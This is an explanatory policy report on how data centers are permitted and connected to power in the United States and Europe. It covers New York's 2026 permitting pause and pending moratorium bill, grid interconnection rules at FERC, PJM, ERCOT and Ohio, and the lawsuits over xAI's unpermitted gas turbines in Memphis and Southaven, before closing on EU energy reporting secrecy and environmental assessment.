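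Labor unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel companies supported BAAJA, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars of projects. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the law the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Oregon's two senators had tried to add a ban on data centers on public land, but Republicans blocked their push for votes on amendments. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) notes that the Senate adopted only one amendment, which the bill's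 negotiators had written.

BAAJA leaves local zoning in place and requires data centers to pay for new power generation and transmission. The payment requirement is a concession to anger over electricity bills, which has driven much of the opposition in states and counties.

### What residents can learn before a vote

Confidentiality agreements are another source of that opposition. A builder often asks local officials to sign one before it reveals what it wants to build. It does this because landowners may otherwise learn that a rich technology company is buying and raise their prices, and competitors may learn where the company plans to expand.

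A nondisclosure agreement can leave residents with little to discuss at a rezoning hearing. Suppose a county's development director signs one in January and spends six months negotiating tax breaks, water supply and a site. In July, a company with an unfamiliar name applies to rezone the land. The public notice gives the location and the proposed zoning, and the hearing is three weeks later. Residents ask who will use the site, how much water it needs and what the county has promised. The director knows the answers but has agreed not to disclose them. Residents may be able to get some documents under public records laws, but many of these laws exempt trade secrets, and a request can take longer than three weeks.

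The elected board can be in a similar position if only a few officials signed the agreement. In Bovens's terms, the builder appears before a forum that cannot ask informed questions. Full disclosure after the vote would not fix this, because the county has the most bargaining power before it grants permission.

*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that recent state bills would prohibit or limit nondisclosure agreements between builders and public officials, in some cases so that the state can collect data on energy or water. These provisions were uncommon in earlier bills. A legislature could instead allow the agreements but set a date by which the main facts must be public, as New York's pending bill would.

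### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on permits for large data centers. It covers facilities that use or could use 50 MW or more. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand these facilities, except applications it had declared complete before July 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the order may affect.

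A permit is discretionary if officials have to use judgment in deciding whether to grant it, and ministerial if they must grant it to anyone who meets fixed requirements. The pause does not cover ministerial permits or local permits, so a project that needs only local approval can proceed. Few projects of this size are likely to need only local approval, since they usually have large backup generators and disturb a lot of land. Even so, builders now have a reason to design sites that don't need the permits covered by the pause.

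New York's order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026) adds that it exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. During the pause, a university could build a cluster with the same chips and power demand as an AI company's commercial training site that would have to wait.

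During the pause, the Department of Public Service is preparing a generic environmental impact statement, which examines a whole type of project, here data centers, rather than a single one. It covers energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Agencies can then build on it when they review a particular site, as National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026) explains. This lets the state consider cumulative effects that separate reviews can miss, for example if ten data centers each took an acceptable amount of water from a river that could not supply all ten.

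Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when the department completes the statement and its findings, so a slow study would extend it. The department has firm dates only for related work on grid connections, with a technical conference due by the end of 2026 and a white paper by February 12, 2027.

The order also called for guidance to help local governments negotiate benefits from builders. The state's draft suggested that builders contribute $1 million per megawatt for infrastructure, housing, training and public services. The builder of a 200 MW facility would pay $200 million, a large sum for a small town but about 4% of the typical cost of an AI data center by Epoch AI's estimate. Because the figure is guidance, a town would still have to negotiate for it.

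New York's legislature had passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports votes of 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. The table compares the bill with the order, based on National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* and Mondaq's *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

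| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered by the pause | 50 MW and up | 20 MW and up |
| Length | Until the generic statement is complete, expected to take about a year | One year |
| Projects that can proceed | Those with complete applications by July 14, 2026 | Those already under construction |
| Statewide study | No deadline | Due within 18 months |
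| Public hearing for each project | No new requirement | At least three months before a permit |
| Renewable energy | No quota | Rising to 90% by 2040 |
| Labor rules | Left to local negotiation | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships and American steel above 5 MW |

The bill's pause would last 12 months, but the study is not due for 18, so the state could resume issuing permits six months before it knew the results. The order avoids this problem by tying the end of the pause to the study, but builders then don't know when the pause will end.

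The bill would do more than the order to inform residents. Builders would have to hold and pay for an in-person hearing in the host community, and announce it 30 days ahead. They would have to disclose the location, expected energy and water use, wastewater effects, and any state or local incentives sought or received. If the hearing came before the local vote, officials could no longer keep those facts confidential until after the vote. The National Law Review's list of required disclosures does not mention the company that will use the computers.

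Hochul's office called the bill complicated and said it would take time to work through with legislators, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). By late November, Hochul had not acted on the bill and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). On December 2, when the bill was on its way to the governor's desk, Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) described support for it among upstate residents and environmental advocates. The law firm Hodgson Russ expects a veto because the order already addresses some of the same concerns, according to its *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

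A veto would leave the pause in force, but it would be less secure than under a statute. Davis Wright Tremaine identifies several open legal questions, including whether a governor can suspend permits by executive action and whether the order creates new regulations without the procedure that state law requires. A statute would largely settle both. A later governor could also withdraw the executive order without the legislature's approval, which repealing a statute would require.

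### Other states, counties and cities

Before New York enacted its moratorium, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that legislators in at least a dozen more states have proposed halts. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) mentions a Texas moratorium of August 3, 2026, pending a state audit, but lists it among bans and proposals under consideration elsewhere. Bernard's survey of state action later that month does not include it. A binding halt in Texas would affect far more construction than New York's, because Texas has about ten times as much planned capacity.

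Legislators are also proposing fewer incentives for data centers. Bernard compared bills from the years up to summer 2025 with bills from the 2026 legislatures. About 98 of the 308 earlier bills (32%) created or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of the 473 later ones (11%). Some of the newer incentives reward builders for reducing harm, for example by capturing waste heat.

Existing tax breaks can remain in force even as the share of new bills offering them falls. By the end of July 2026, states had adopted 47 of the newer measures. Sixteen imposed regulations, nine reduced incentives and twelve called for data or studies. The two that increased incentives both dated from April 2025. Bernard tracks the bills for Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, but the shift is large enough that classifying some bills differently would probably not reverse it. He doubts that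 studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much.

Cities and counties have also acted, including Seattle, which paused new data centers while it studies their effects. A local moratorium usually freezes new applications for a fixed period while planners write permanent rules on noise, water, distance from homes and similar concerns. The rules may matter more than the pause, since they apply to every project that follows. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national halt that would last until AI safety laws pass.

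Builders have challenged several local halts in court, and Mondaq describes three cases in which the halts had different weaknesses. Hill County adopted the first county moratorium in Texas. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. The commissioners repealed the moratorium after two weeks and adopted a development checklist instead, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. The court never ruled, so the case set no precedent, but a small county may be unwilling to risk $100 million for a ruling. Texas has the country's largest set of planned projects, and the case also shows how little control many of its rural residents have over them.

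In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed in a permit that the land's zoning allowed it by right. The company argues that this gave it vested rights, which protect a builder from later rule changes if it has relied on an official approval. It also alleges that county officials planned the moratorium behind closed doors.

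Imperial County, California, used an emergency ordinance to stop what would be the state's largest data center. The developer argues that such an ordinance requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition does not count as one. At a hearing in July 2026, the judge pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified the freeze.

These cases suggest that a halt is safest when state law clearly authorizes it, officials adopt it before a builder has an approval to rely on, and the record contains evidence of harm. But counties often act after residents discover a project, when the builder may already have bought land and started designing the site. Earlier disclosure would help a county write its rules before the builder has spent much money.

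### The dispute over halts

Builders argue that a halt hurts good projects along with bad ones. Digital Realty, a data center operator, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment to other states and that "a one-year pause isn't the right approach". *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reports a similar argument from business groups. Whether investment moves depends on how fast a builder could get power elsewhere, which a later section examines.

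Unions want the construction work. In Illinois, the POWER Act would require data centers to pay for their energy supply, disclose their water use and limit noise and diesel generators. It stalled in spring 2026 after industry groups, unions and local officials raised concerns about jobs and tax revenue, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Advocates rally at Illinois Capitol for data center power bill*. Unions opposed the bill even though it would regulate data centers without halting them. They do not oppose every condition, however. The New York bill's wage and apprenticeship rules would benefit their members if construction resumes.

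Tax revenue is a serious argument for approving a data center in a town that depends on a few employers, because a data center can pay a lot of property tax while using few public services. The argument is weaker where the town has already given up much of that revenue to attract the project, and residents cannot judge the deal if the incentives are confidential.

Residents at the rally in Illinois complained of noise at night, polluted air, heavy water use and higher power bills, all of which affect people who had no part in the deal. NPR Illinois' *‘Time is up’* (2026) reports that Lori McKiernan, a community organizer in Springfield, said people were tired of fighting alone without help from the legislature. A county with a few planners has to negotiate with a company that employs specialists in land, water and energy. Statewide rules would make it harder for a builder to play one county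 against another.

The environmental law group Earthjustice (2026) adds that households could have to pay for power plants and lines built for data centers that never open. This risk is a strong reason to write rules before approving projects, since New York has nearly 12 GW of large connection requests pending and some are probably speculative. It is a weaker reason to stop issuing environmental permits, because regulators could change how utilities charge for connections without halting permits.

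Only one in three Americans approves of the fast pace of construction, and most would oppose a data center in their own community, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Hochul made the pause central to her successful reelection campaign, and anger over data centers and electricity prices helped Democrats win control of Congress in November 2026. Despite public support for stricter rules, Illinois legislators again failed to agree on the POWER Act in the session after the election. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports that labor, industry and environmental groups remained divided over water disclosure, community benefits and backup generators, and that negotiators hoped to have new language by December 18.

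A pause can give legislators time to settle such disputes before more projects get permission, but it may expire before they agree. New York would then have to choose between extending the pause and approving data centers under the rules that prompted it.

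## Electricity connections and air permits in the United States

Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it, so some builders with land-use approval open sooner by installing on-site gas turbines, which are subject to the Clean Air Act. The AI company xAI did this for its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and ran dozens of turbines there and in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, without air permits.

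### How a large user joins the grid

Homes draw power from local distribution wires, but a user of more than about 20 MW usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the clean energy nonprofit RMI. Suppose the company planning a 300 MW data center on farmland has won its rezoning vote. The company and the local utility then send the owner of the transmission lines a request that gives the site's location, size, voltage and opening date. In many regions, the owner works with a regional grid operator, which runs the lines of many owners and the wholesale power market. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states and 67 million people, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

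Engineers then do three studies. A feasibility study gives a rough cost and schedule. A system impact study simulates the grid with the new data center on it, typically at the summer and winter peaks and in spring hours when demand is low. If a line or transformer would violate reliability standards, the engineers specify an upgrade. Finally, a facilities study produces designs detailed enough to build from. The company usually pays more at each stage, then signs a connection agreement and in many cases posts financial security. RMI estimates that the process takes several months to several years from request to full power.

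| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Request | Local utility and transmission owner |
| Studies | Transmission owner, with the regional grid operator where there is one |
| Connection agreement | The company and the utility, under rules that regulators approve |
| Transmission charges | FERC, the federal energy regulator |
| Retail rates | State utility commission |

The studies separate new equipment that serves only the data center, such as a substation and the line to it, from upgrades to the wider network, which can be far from the site. The data center normally pays for the equipment that serves it alone. Utilities usually spread the cost of network upgrades across all customers because everyone uses the network.

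None of these studies covers whether there are enough power plants. PJM's July 2026 auction for 2028/2029 generating capacity fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable supply, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM then proposed an emergency purchase of up to that amount, with commitments lasting up to 15 years and an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. The maximum cost would be about $1.4 billion a year (6,831 × $555 × 365). FERC suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, partly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the bill among local utility areas.

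### Why the queues are long

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM blames its delays on slow and duplicate studies, speculative requests and the shortage of generation.

Speculative requests delay other projects. Engineers have to plan for every site a builder is considering, and when the builder withdraws a request, they may have to redo the studies of projects that relied on the same upgrades.

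Applying is also cheap. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and up to $300,000 in deposits for its main study of a large user, as FERC (2026) describes in an order to PJM. FERC found that the deposits would discourage speculation, but a 300 MW AI data center costs more than $10 billion at Epoch AI's typical price, so a serious builder could easily afford ten applications. FERC commissioner David Rosner favors requirements that rise at each stage of the study, according to Construction Dive. These should work better, since they would add little to the cost of one real project but a lot to the cost of keeping ten possible projects open.

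In Texas, the first round of grid operator ERCOT's new study process included about 300 proposed data centers of at least 75 MW each, or at least 22.5 GW in total. Walton (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to audit these proposals by December 10, 2026, and could not continue the studies until it finished the audit.

PJM proposed in November 2026 to study data centers and power plants together, in 12 months instead of two years. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has warned that combining the studies could cause longer delays. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so even if the plan works, the first results would come in late 2028. Faster studies would not speed up the construction of power lines and plants.

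### The federal rulemaking and the states

When a data center connects to an interstate transmission line to buy power from its local utility, FERC regulates the line and the state regulates the sale.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had traditionally left the connection of large electricity users to utilities and states. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 MW to transmission lines, and to act by April 30, 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) argues that connecting to a transmission line is part of transmission service, and notes that FERC has had standard rules for connecting large power plants since 2003. It adds that large users' connections directly affect wholesale prices, and that the proposal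 would not regulate retail sales or the siting of power plants.

All 19 state commissions that filed comments were concerned that FERC would or could intrude on their authority over retail service, according to *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. Some companies that wanted faster connections were also wary. Meta warned that a detailed national rule could slow down procedures that already worked well, and the power producer Talen expected lawsuits that would delay new generation.

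On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing rules for large electricity users or propose new ones. It has not issued a national rule, but McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* notes that the rulemaking remains open. The orders do not bind utilities outside the six regions, including those in most of the Southeast and much of the West. ERCOT, whose grid lies entirely within Texas, is largely outside FERC's authority.

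In the orders, FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for large users, including the studies and the cost of network upgrades. It left the states in charge of retail rates, siting, and who may sell power to a data center, as Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains. FERC's claim is narrower than the states had feared, but they could still challenge it in court.

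FERC enforced the same division against PJM in October 2026. PJM had proposed to cut power first to large new users that had not arranged new generation to match their demand. FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that Rosner agreed noncritical data centers should lose power before ordinary customers but said state regulators had to make that rule. PJM expects supply to become tight in 2027, so its 13 states have little time to write their rules.

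All six grid operators have answered the June orders, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Most would offer earlier connections to data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is strained. PJM would require these users to reduce demand within five minutes of being told to. It would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. SPP already has a temporary service that lets large users connect for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades. New England's operator would require users that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

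FERC had not ruled on these proposals as of early December 2026. PJM has asked for a ruling by mid-March 2027, 120 days after its November 16 filing. In its June order, FERC described a timely study as one finished within 60 to 90 days of a request. PJM's 12-month process, which also covers power plants, would take at least four times as long.

### Texas and Ohio

Texas has settled by statute questions that PJM's states still have to decide. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, is aimed at the speculative requests that fill the queue. New users of 75 MW or more must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, give financial security, and disclose whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or drop the project.

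If supply runs short, the law also lets ERCOT order large users to run their backup generators or reduce their demand, provided they have enough backup generation. Large sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during forced outages. ERCOT can also pay large users that volunteer to reduce demand when given advance notice. Running backup generators keeps power available for homes, but most of these generators burn diesel, so people near the data center breathe more pollution.

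Ohio has focused on cost. In July 2025, the state's utility commission approved a tariff, or set of rates and conditions, for new data centers above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including four years while their demand ramps up. They must also prove they can afford these payments, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

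AEP Ohio's pending data center requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. A drop this large suggests that many applicants had been reserving power they were not sure they would use, though some of the companies that left may have had real projects they could build more cheaply elsewhere.

### Who pays for unused power

Suppose the utility spends $100 million on network upgrades for the 300 MW data center on farmland, and the company then loses its main customer and never opens the site. If the utility charges customers for upgrades in proportion to the electricity they use, the company pays nothing because the site uses none, and the utility's other customers pay the full $100 million.

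Under a tariff like Ohio's, the company would have to pay for 255 MW (85% of 300). At an assumed charge of $5 per kilowatt per month, it would owe about $1.3 million a month, or $15.3 million a year. Over the eight years after the ramp-up, it would pay $122 million, enough to cover the upgrades, not counting interest. But if the builder had set up a separate company for the project and that company went bankrupt, the utility could collect only from the security it held. Other customers might have to pay the rest.

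SPP has instead proposed capping what customers across the region pay for each new connection at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. For this site, the per-megawatt limit would be $150 million, so the $25 million cap would apply. The company would be responsible for the other $75 million and would have to back it with security. The $25 million cap would apply to any site above 50 MW, so the share that other customers pay would shrink as projects get more expensive.

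State tariffs cannot fully solve the problem, because some upgrades serve several states. PJM divides half the cost of its largest transmission projects among local areas according to their peak demand. If a data center never opens, it doesn't raise its area's peak demand or share of the cost, so customers in other states help pay for lines built to serve it. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Most of that growth came from data centers. FERC now wants grid operators to use standard contracts that make large users cover more of these costs.

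### On-site turbines and the Clean Air Act

Builders that generate their own power usually still want a grid connection as a backup. PJM used to let such sites subtract their own generation from the demand used to calculate their grid charges. Under FERC's orders, a site can generally subtract no more than 50 MW, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains. A 300 MW data center that generates all its own power could therefore have to pay for 250 MW of grid service or agree to limit how much it draws from the grid.

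The main legal obstacle is usually the air permit, which a state or local agency normally issues under the EPA's supervision. In areas with acceptable air quality, a site with simple gas turbines needs a major construction permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. A site needs a federal operating permit if it could emit 100 tons a year of such a pollutant, or 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde. The thresholds can be lower where the air is dirty, and states usually require simpler permits for smaller sources.

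Regulators count a site's potential emissions, the total its turbines would emit if they all ran at full power all year, unless a permit sets a lower limit. In the Southaven case, the plaintiffs estimated that 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 63 tons each. At that rate, a site with two turbines would need an operating permit, and a site with four would need a major construction permit.

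To get the construction permit, a builder must use the best available pollution controls and show that the plant will not raise the area's air pollution above federal limits. The public can comment on the draft permit, and the agency must decide within a year after the application is complete.

The Clean Air Act has no general exemption for temporary power plants, so companies have relied on rules for mobile equipment. Under those rules, a portable engine that stays in one place for less than 12 months can count as a "nonroad" engine and avoid a permit for stationary sources. Trailer-mounted turbines look portable, but data centers use them like any other power plant. In January 2026, the EPA took the position that such turbines are not mobile sources, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

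The EPA also issued new emission standards for turbines that month. They include a category for temporary turbines, which can stay at a site for up to 24 months and face looser limits than many permanent turbines do. The standards are separate from permit requirements, so a temporary turbine that meets them may still need a permit.

The EPA also plans to let companies build more while they wait for an air permit. Traditionally, a builder without a permit could clear land and plan the site, but could not lay foundations for a major source of pollution. In September 2025, the EPA told regulators in Arizona that a company could start building the parts of a chip factory that emit no pollution before getting a permit, and announced that it would write a rule along these lines. A data center company could likewise build its server halls while regulators review its turbines. The review would then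 delay the opening only if it outlasted construction. But the company would have spent billions of dollars by the time residents commented on the turbines, which would make it harder for regulators to refuse the permit.

### xAI in Memphis

In 2024, xAI turned an empty factory in southwest Memphis into a data center called Colossus. The company says this took 122 days. The local utility could supply only a small part of the power at first, so xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the view that it did not need to regulate portable turbines that stayed for less than a year.

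Reusing a building also helped xAI open the site in 122 days, so the missing permit doesn't explain all of the time saved. But if xAI had applied at the start and waited a full year for permission to run the turbines, the site would have opened about eight months later, unless the company had found other power.

Residents of nearby neighborhoods, most of them Black, complained that the turbines added to pollution from a refinery, a steel mill and other industry. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, gave notice in June 2025 that it planned to sue. BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits* reports that the center said xAI had installed at least 35 turbines that could emit more than 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The center had shown with aerial thermal images that most of the turbines were running. After claims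 that half of them were being removed, it flew over again on June 15 and counted 26, including three new ones.

In July 2025, the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. xAI removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Residents got pollution limits and a smaller plant, but only about a year after the first turbines arrived.

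Air measurements have not settled how much harm the turbines did. A company hired by the city sampled the air at three sites on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The law center objected that the tests left out ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data center had risen by 79% since before it opened. A rise in peaks does not show how much pollution residents breathed over a year, and satellite data alone cannot separate the turbines' emissions from other sources. Two days of samples are even weaker evidence about a plant that runs all year. Continuous monitors near homes, installed before the turbines started, would have provided much better evidence.

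### The move to Southaven

xAI built its next data center, Colossus 2, in Memphis too, but put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, across the Mississippi state line. Mississippi regulators, not the Shelby County Health Department, therefore decided whether they needed permits. In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers. It did not require permits.

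By April 2026, the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW, according to a complaint the NAACP filed in federal court that month. The NAACP estimated that these turbines could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, nearly twice the federal threshold. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the number of turbines later rose to 69. The NAACP now says the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. All of these emissions figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements.

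The NAACP argues that the turbines form an ordinary power plant and that xAI needed permits before it built and ran them. It wants the court to stop xAI from running them until the company gets permits. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, replied that the turbines were mobile and that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. It also argued that the part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue polluters is unconstitutional, because enforcing the law is the government's job.

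The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June 2026 and asked the judge to dismiss it. The department argued that the government could end such a suit on its own authority, that Mississippi had decided no permit was required, and that the data center was vital to national security because the military uses xAI's Grok models.

Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, finding that Congress had meant to let people sue even when federal and state governments choose not to enforce the law. On October 30, she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she had yet to decide whether to order an immediate halt to the turbines.

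The rulings remove xAI's main defense for operating without permits and let the case continue, but they do not impose a penalty. If the NAACP wins, the court can order civil penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. For a single violation lasting a year, the maximum would be about $45 million, or 0.2 percent of the $20 billion investment xAI has announced in Southaven. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Judges can set much lower penalties, so xAI may still gain more from opening early than it pays in fines.

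The case also shows why citizen suits matter. Local and state agencies had accepted the claim that the turbines were temporary, and the Justice Department tried to end the suit even though the EPA had rejected that claim. Without the NAACP's suit, xAI would not have had to defend its reading of the law in court.

In August 2026, the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger plant that has permits, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Mississippi normally allows temporary turbines for up to 12 months, but has given xAI five more months for some of its turbines because the permanent ones are late. The extension could run out months before the new plant is ready, and the state would then have to extend it again or make xAI turn the turbines off.

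## Disclosure, planning and grid rules in the European Union and Britain

The European Union makes operators of all but the smallest data centers report their energy and water use every year, but it keeps most of the figures for individual sites secret. It is also negotiating two laws that would speed up permits. National authorities decide where data centers go and when they get power, and Irish authorities halted nearly all new grid connections for data centers around Dublin. In Britain, ministers have taken some planning decisions away from local councils, and they had to concede that their approval of a data center at Iver, west of London, was unlawful.

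### What operators report and what the public can see

Residents near American data centers often cannot find out how much water or electricity a site uses. The EU took up the same problem in 2023 when it revised its Energy Efficiency Directive, which sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws. The details are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted under the directive.

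The reporting duty applies to sites whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, or about five racks of AI chips. Operators report their energy and water use, how much waste heat they reuse and how much of their power is renewable, along with data on their equipment and traffic. The first reports were due in September 2024, and reports on the previous year are now due each May 15, according to the industry association EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. Sites above 1 megawatt must also put their waste heat to use unless they can show that this is not feasible, according to Covington's *The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and its Impact on Datacenters* (2025).

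Article 5 of the delegated regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's figures confidential, on the ground that disclosure would affect operators' commercial interests. The public sees only totals, such as the combined water use of all reporting sites in a country. A town deciding whether to let a data center expand cannot look up how much water the first phase used.

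Schmidt and Joyner (2026) compared drafts for *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* and found that the confidentiality article came from the industry. The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, provided only that the data would be published in aggregated form. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then proposed identical wording for a new confidentiality article, and the final text included it almost word for word. In early 2025, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the data confidential.

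Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that commercial confidentiality should be decided case by case. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission told reporters that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. People close to the matter said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public.

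Only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, have filed reports, which implies that about 1,400 have not. The Commission considers 80% of the reported data reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, it has sound figures for less than 30% of eligible sites. Secrecy has therefore not led to much compliance, though publication alone might not improve it either. The Netherlands published the reports it received in 2024, and Uptime Institute counted 80 facilities in them, while the Dutch industry association listed 128 in the country. Some of the missing sites may have been too small to be required to report.

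The directive leaves penalties to the member states. Germany's energy efficiency law allows fines of up to €100,000, which would pay for less than 3 kilowatts of an AI data center at Epoch AI's figure for typical construction cost. Ireland is still writing Article 12 of the directive, which contains the reporting duty, into national law, according to the Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*. In Bovens's terms, operators must explain themselves to a forum, but the forum rarely imposes consequences.

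The European Commission plans an energy label for each data center, like those on refrigerators. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* reports that the Commission published a revised draft in July 2026. The law firm Philip Lee notes that information on a site's label would be public while the rest stayed confidential. In an earlier draft, the Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) set classes from A to G by power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Class A requires 1.15 or less, and class G is anything above 1.9. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 40% to the computers' demand in AI data centers at peak. A site with that overhead would have a ratio of 1.4 and fall in class D.

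The ratio measures only efficiency, so a site whose computers draw 500 MW could earn an A while drawing 550 MW in total. A site with old cooling whose computers draw 1 MW could get an F while drawing less than 2 MW in total. People worried about local power supply or emissions would need to know total consumption.

### What environmental assessment covers

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires a study before authorities approve a project likely to have significant effects on the environment. Some types of large project always need one. For others, national authorities decide case by case, a step called screening. The directive does not list data centers, so they usually fall under it as urban or industrial development, or because of their backup generators. Combustion plants with a thermal capacity of 300 MW or more always need a study. A data center whose diesel generators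 produce about 120 MW of electricity could reach that threshold, since the engines turn roughly 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity.

The study covers health, wildlife, land, water, air, climate and landscape. As under NEPA in the United States, the authority can approve a harmful project after considering the study, but separate EU laws on nature and water set stricter limits. A project that would damage a protected habitat can go ahead only if it has no suitable alternative, serves an overriding public interest and compensates for the damage.

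Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, argues that these assessments miss much of the harm. They examine one new site at a time, so they do not adequately capture the cumulative effects of many data centers, and they do not cover facilities already running. Existing laws also leave gaps around effects specific to AI. The EU AI Act, for example, makes developers document the computing resources used to develop a model but largely ignores the energy used to run it for users.

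The directive requires builders to describe how their project's effects would combine with those of existing and approved projects, so the criticism about cumulative effects is a little too broad. It does not require the same for projects still awaiting approval, so builders who apply at the same time can leave out one another's effects. Le Goff's point about sites in operation is harder to answer, because an assessment done before construction cannot show how hard an operator will later run its chips.

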